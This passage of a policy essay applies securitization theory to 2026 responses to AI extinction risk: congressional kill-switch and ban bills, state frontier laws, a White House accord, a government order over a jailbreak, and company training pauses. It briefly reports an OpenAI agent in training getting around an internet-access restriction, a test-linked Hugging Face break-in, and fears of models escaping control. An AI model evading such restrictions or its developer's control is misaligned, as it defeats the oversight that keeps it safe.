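| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Representatives Lieu and Moran | If passed | No | No, "catastrophic harm" | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | If passed | No | No, catastrophic risk | Not passed; sponsors revising it |
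| Training pauses, August and September | OpenAI | No | No | No, security failures | August pause over; September pause tied to new safeguards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 23 September | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | If passed | Partly: would halt lawful work, but by ordinary statute | Yes | Not passed; Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January |
| White House Accord, 29 September | President Trump and six companies | No | No | No | First deadline is 31 December |
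| Frontier AI laws | California, New York, Illinois | Yes | No | No, catastrophic risk | California's in force; New York's starts on 1 January 2027; Illinois has passed one |
| Training delay and 14-day rule, announced 30 November | Anthropic | No | No | No, "a higher standard of safety" | Training on hold until at least January |

### The accord

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The "super intelligence" in its name may just mean AI, because Trump had just told the United Nations that his government would use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", which he thought sounded fake. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

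The parties set dates at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies say only that they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Companies listed on a stock exchange already have to pay outside auditors to check their accounts, and regulators can punish them if they don't. The accord copies the use of outside auditors but includes no penalties.

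Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. However, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord illustrates why a change of policy is poor evidence that an audience has accepted a claim. On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He signed the accord 15 days later. The controls the companies promised are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which fits that summer's hacking incidents much better than the risk of extinction.

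### The bills in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only response in the table whose sponsors gave human extinction as their reason. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, quotes Sanders calling AI "an existential threat to humanity" that "must be treated as such". The bill would:

- permanently ban any AI that exceeds people's abilities in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity;
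- pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules;
- have that department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone builds;
- punish offenders with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

The sponsors compare these sentences with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar particularly wanted to stop AI models from building more advanced versions of themselves. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

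The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats take over the House in January, but their new leadership may not want it either. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that on 8 October the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Brett Guthrie both rejected a slowdown, though both support a kill switch. Lieu has since won his party's fourth-highest House post.

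Congressman Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. His *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) gives "catastrophic harm" as the danger. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

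A company that earns exactly $500 million a year from a system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the smaller fine would wipe out that income. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to defy an emergency order for months.

A shutdown order would be less of an emergency measure than it sounds, because Congress would grant the power beforehand and officials would use it against a particular system after an incident, much as they ground an aircraft. The bill's narrow scope is a more serious problem. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have applied to that attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. It would probably also not cover a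 model that escapes its developer's control before release, which is what many of the researchers fear.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and admit licensed outside assessors. According to WLRN, it would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. His Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, was still circulating a revised outline on 19 November, and no new text had appeared a week later. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January.

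### The state laws

The states have gone furthest in passing binding rules, and their rules are the most ordinary. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and not punish employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Because the law covers disasters far smaller than extinction, people can support it without believing in extinction risk.

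The original FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Trahan's revised outline would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum. The dispute is therefore the usual American one over which level of government should regulate an industry, and nobody on either side has asked for emergency powers.

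### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials cited national security authorities and ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

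The US directive that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes closer to an extraordinary measure than any other response in the table. Anthropic had no chance to argue its case first, and the letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports Anthropic's reply that the method had turned up only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company called the order a probable misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

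Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaws, and the government has not published its side. But on either account the referent object was the United States, and the danger was foreigners misusing the model. The order rested on export control law, which lets officials act quickly without explaining much. The case shows that the government can already stop an AI model in an afternoon. Officials used this power three months before Jacob Coxon's warning, and nobody has reported them using it since on the grounds that AI might end humanity.

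### When a company pauses itself

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped work that no law required them to stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt in August to some of the company's reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume once it was confident in its new safeguards, rather than on a set date.

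Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company acted "proactively". *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

On the strict test, an emergency measure must suspend a rule. Such a pause does not qualify, because a company may postpone its own products whenever it likes. Nobody outside the company has to agree, so the step that theorists call acceptance never takes place. A pause of this kind is also easy to abandon. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's earlier pledge, in June, applied only if every rival slowed down too. The November delay does not depend on rivals, but Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied.

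Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, defines securitization in a way that could include company pauses. Her *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* (2016) argues that a securitization succeeds when an actor declares a threat, the actor or somebody under its instructions then behaves differently, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to the threat. The audience need not consent. Amodei declared a threat and his company changed its plans, but it is doubtful that he justified the change by the threat. His stated reasons, better security and alignment, are matters of good practice rather than responses to an emergency, so the delay is a weak case even on Floyd's definition. OpenAI's pauses are weaker still, because the company was responding to its own security failures, as a factory does when it stops a production line after an accident.

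A joint pause would be different because rivals that agree to hold back products normally risk breaking competition law. If a government exempted AI companies from that law so that they could slow down together, and justified this as a way to prevent human extinction, the exemption would be an extraordinary measure in the strict sense, even though the companies would still be restraining themselves. Amodei asked in September for the industry to coordinate, so a government may eventually have to decide whether to grant such an exemption.

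### The case against emergency politics

Members of the Copenhagen School, especially Wæver, generally prefer desecuritization, so they would not see the lack of emergency measures as a failure. The 1998 book describes security as negative, "a failure to deal with issues as normal politics". Several of Wæver's reasons for this preference also apply to AI.

One argument against emergency measures is that they can expand state power. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Ole Wæver's 1993 warning that states may use securitization to expand their power without good reason. As an extreme possibility, they mention mass surveillance to find anyone developing a destructive technology. A permanent ban on superintelligence could push a government towards such surveillance even if its officials didn't want it. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving at the rate Epoch AI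 estimated, it would fall more than 10,000-fold in nine years. Inspectors who can enforce a ban today by watching a few dozen data centres would then have to watch many smaller ones.

Emergency powers also go to whoever holds office, not to the people who raised the alarm. In September 2026 the President told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." An official who accepts that AI is enormously powerful may conclude that his country needs it first. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that, at the extreme, a state that feared falling behind might attack another's data centres.

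Secrecy is another drawback of emergency measures, and the June order is a small example. Hundreds of millions of people used the affected models, and none of them could read the government's reasons. A court or a newspaper could hardly have judged whether the order was sensible.

Alarms can also be false, as the claims about Iraq's weapons were, and those claims led to a war. A false alarm about AI could delay medicines or send engineers to prison for building something harmless, and it would make people less willing to listen to the next warning. If autumn 2027 passes quietly, many members of Congress will conclude that Hinton was wrong to give them "maybe a year" to act, although a quiet autumn would not show that the danger had gone.

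Defenders of emergency action, including Sanders, reply that a false alarm does less harm than extinction. This argument is strong if the emergency is short, but emergencies tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, during the hostage crisis, and his successors have renewed it every year.

### Floyd's conditions for a just securitization

Floyd thinks securitization can be right or wrong depending on the case. In *The Morality of Security* (2019) she adapts just war theory to ask when a securitization is morally permissible, how people should conduct it, and when they must end it. Unlike Wæver, she holds that observers can and must judge whether a threat is real. The table paraphrases her 11 conditions.

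| Condition | Does it turn on whether the threat is real? |
|---|---|
| **Starting** | |
| 1. There is an objective existential threat | Yes, entirely |
| 2. The thing protected deserves protection, because it helps to meet basic human needs | No |
| 3. The securitizing actor sincerely intends to protect it | No |
| 4. The expected good outweighs the expected harm | Yes |
| 5. Securitization is more likely to succeed than the alternatives | Partly |
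| **Conduct** | |
| 6. The measures address only the threat in question | Partly |
| 7. They are effective and do the least harm possible | Partly |
| 8. Those who carry them out respect relevant human rights | No |
| **Ending** | |
| 9. Emergency treatment stops once the threat is neutralized, or at once if it was unjust | Yes |
| 10. Somebody declares the end publicly, and the measures stop | No |
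| 11. Afterwards, people take steps to prevent a new emergency | No |

The Sanders-Casar bill is the best case to test against these conditions because it is the most drastic proposal and the only one that its sponsors justified by extinction. The first condition is that the threat is real. If the bill fails it, Floyd's theory treats the bill as unjust, even if it meets every other condition and whatever its sponsors believe.

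The experts disagree about Condition 1. Neither the survey median of 10% nor the hacking incidents establish an objective threat to everyone's survival. LeCun would say the bill fails this condition, and Hinton would say it passes.

**Condition 2** is easily met, because humanity deserves protection if anything does. A state's lead over its rivals would be much harder to defend as something people need to live, so the condition favours claims on behalf of humanity over claims about winning a race.

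**Condition 3** concerns Sanders and Casar because they want the measure. Critics may suspect that Sanders, who has long opposed the power of technology billionaires, is using extinction as a convenient new argument against them, but he can sincerely hold both reasons for the policy. He has also publicly ranked human survival above jobs, privacy and democracy, which would be odd if he did not mean it.

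Some invented figures can illustrate **Condition 4**. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would soon prevent 1% of those deaths, so that a one-year pause would lead to 600,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. With eight billion people alive, the pause saves more lives than are lost if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points. If a pause removes a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.075%. If it removes only a hundredth, the risk has to be above 0.75%. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% by 2100 lies between the two, so people who agree about the danger could still disagree about the pause because they differ on how much it would reduce the risk. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour pausing, and the harm done by enforcement, which would count against it.

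**Condition 5** depends largely on China. Guthrie told the October meeting that "China's not going to stop". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, draws the opposite lesson. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, longer than any lead the United States has, so only an international agreement can provide the time. He wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail. The bill would also make an international ban a goal of American policy. Nobody has tried this, so neither man has much evidence. The condition also requires a comparison with ordinary politics, which has produced very little federal law on AI in the United States.

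Conditions 6 and 7 count against parts of the bill. Its definition of superintelligence includes any AI that exceeds people in most domains, whether or not it threatens anyone. The sponsors could answer that nobody can tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one beforehand. A narrower measure, such as Amodei's mandatory wait before a new model can help improve its successor, would do less harm, but it would be better only if it prevented the catastrophe. Comparing the two measures requires some view of how extinction would happen.

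Condition 8 does not rule out long prison sentences if the offence is clear and the trial fair. An offence defined by "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity" is not clear, because an engineer could not be sure in advance whether a system had them. The June order raises a different question of rights, since it shut people out of their own work because of their nationality.

The pause fits Floyd's condition 9 better than the ban does, because it would end when the new department had its rules in place. The ban is permanent, and Floyd could accept that only if superintelligence always remained dangerous. By contrast, the signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement set conditions for ending the ban they called for.

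Conditions 10 and 11 would apply only after a securitization. A government could satisfy them by announcing the end of the pause and keeping inspectors in place, so that it would not need another pause at the next alarm.

### When securitization would be a duty

In *The Duty to Secure* (2024), Floyd goes further and argues that securitization can be morally required. To be required, it must be not only just but also a last resort, meaning that less harmful ways of dealing with the threat have failed or plainly would fail. She places the duty first on states, which owe protection to their own people.

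If the extinction threat is real, Floyd's argument could give the American and Chinese governments a duty to declare an emergency, because between them they have authority over most frontier developers. But the last-resort test isn't met on the evidence available in December 2026. Congress has not tried licensing, compulsory testing or a shutdown power. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and New York's has not taken effect. A government could argue that it has no such duty while it still has ordinary laws to pass.

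That answer weakens the longer the laws take. A government cannot keep using ordinary remedies as an excuse if it neglects them. And if the danger were close, trying each remedy in turn might leave too little time for an emergency measure to work. The last-resort test thus depends on how quickly the threat is coming, which is what people know least about.

### Risk management and the problem of speed

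Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend handling AI's dangers through conventional policy. They want governments to build trust with one another, manage risks openly and by common standards, and adapt existing regulation as the technology changes. In time, AI would become an ordinary political subject, as medicines are. This approach makes international agreement easier. It also avoids most of what Wæver fears, since regulators publish their rules and courts can review them.

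Amodei similarly thinks that "with the right choices" the risks can become very small. thezvi describes this as relying on operational excellence and a moderate amount of caution. thezvi concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doesn't expect the same method to be adequate for superintelligence.

The strongest objection to risk management is that it is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. In the United States, 11 AI bills cleared a House committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. At that rate, the two years it might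 take to pass a law would bring as much progress as four years at the old speed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that policymakers must balance urgency against the time it takes to build good regulation, but they do not say what to do if good regulation takes too long.

The reply is conditional, because faster progress on well-specified tasks does not necessarily mean that a catastrophe is approaching. Someone who shares LeCun's view can accept METR's figure and still see no reason to hurry. A rushed law may also set the wrong thresholds and then be hard to change.

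Governments can prepare to act quickly without declaring an emergency by passing a law now that lets officials stop a dangerous system later. The shutdown power in the kill switch bill and the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would both do this, and the scientists who met in Venice in 2024 asked for something similar between states. This is the most promising answer to the objection, and it has some support in both parties. It would not satisfy Lifland, who thinks there are too few years to learn how to control such systems, a problem that a shutdown order does not solve. Such a law also works only if somebody notices the danger in time, the power covers unreleased models, and the official who holds it is willing to act. Under both bills that official would be a cabinet secretary, whom the President can dismiss at will.
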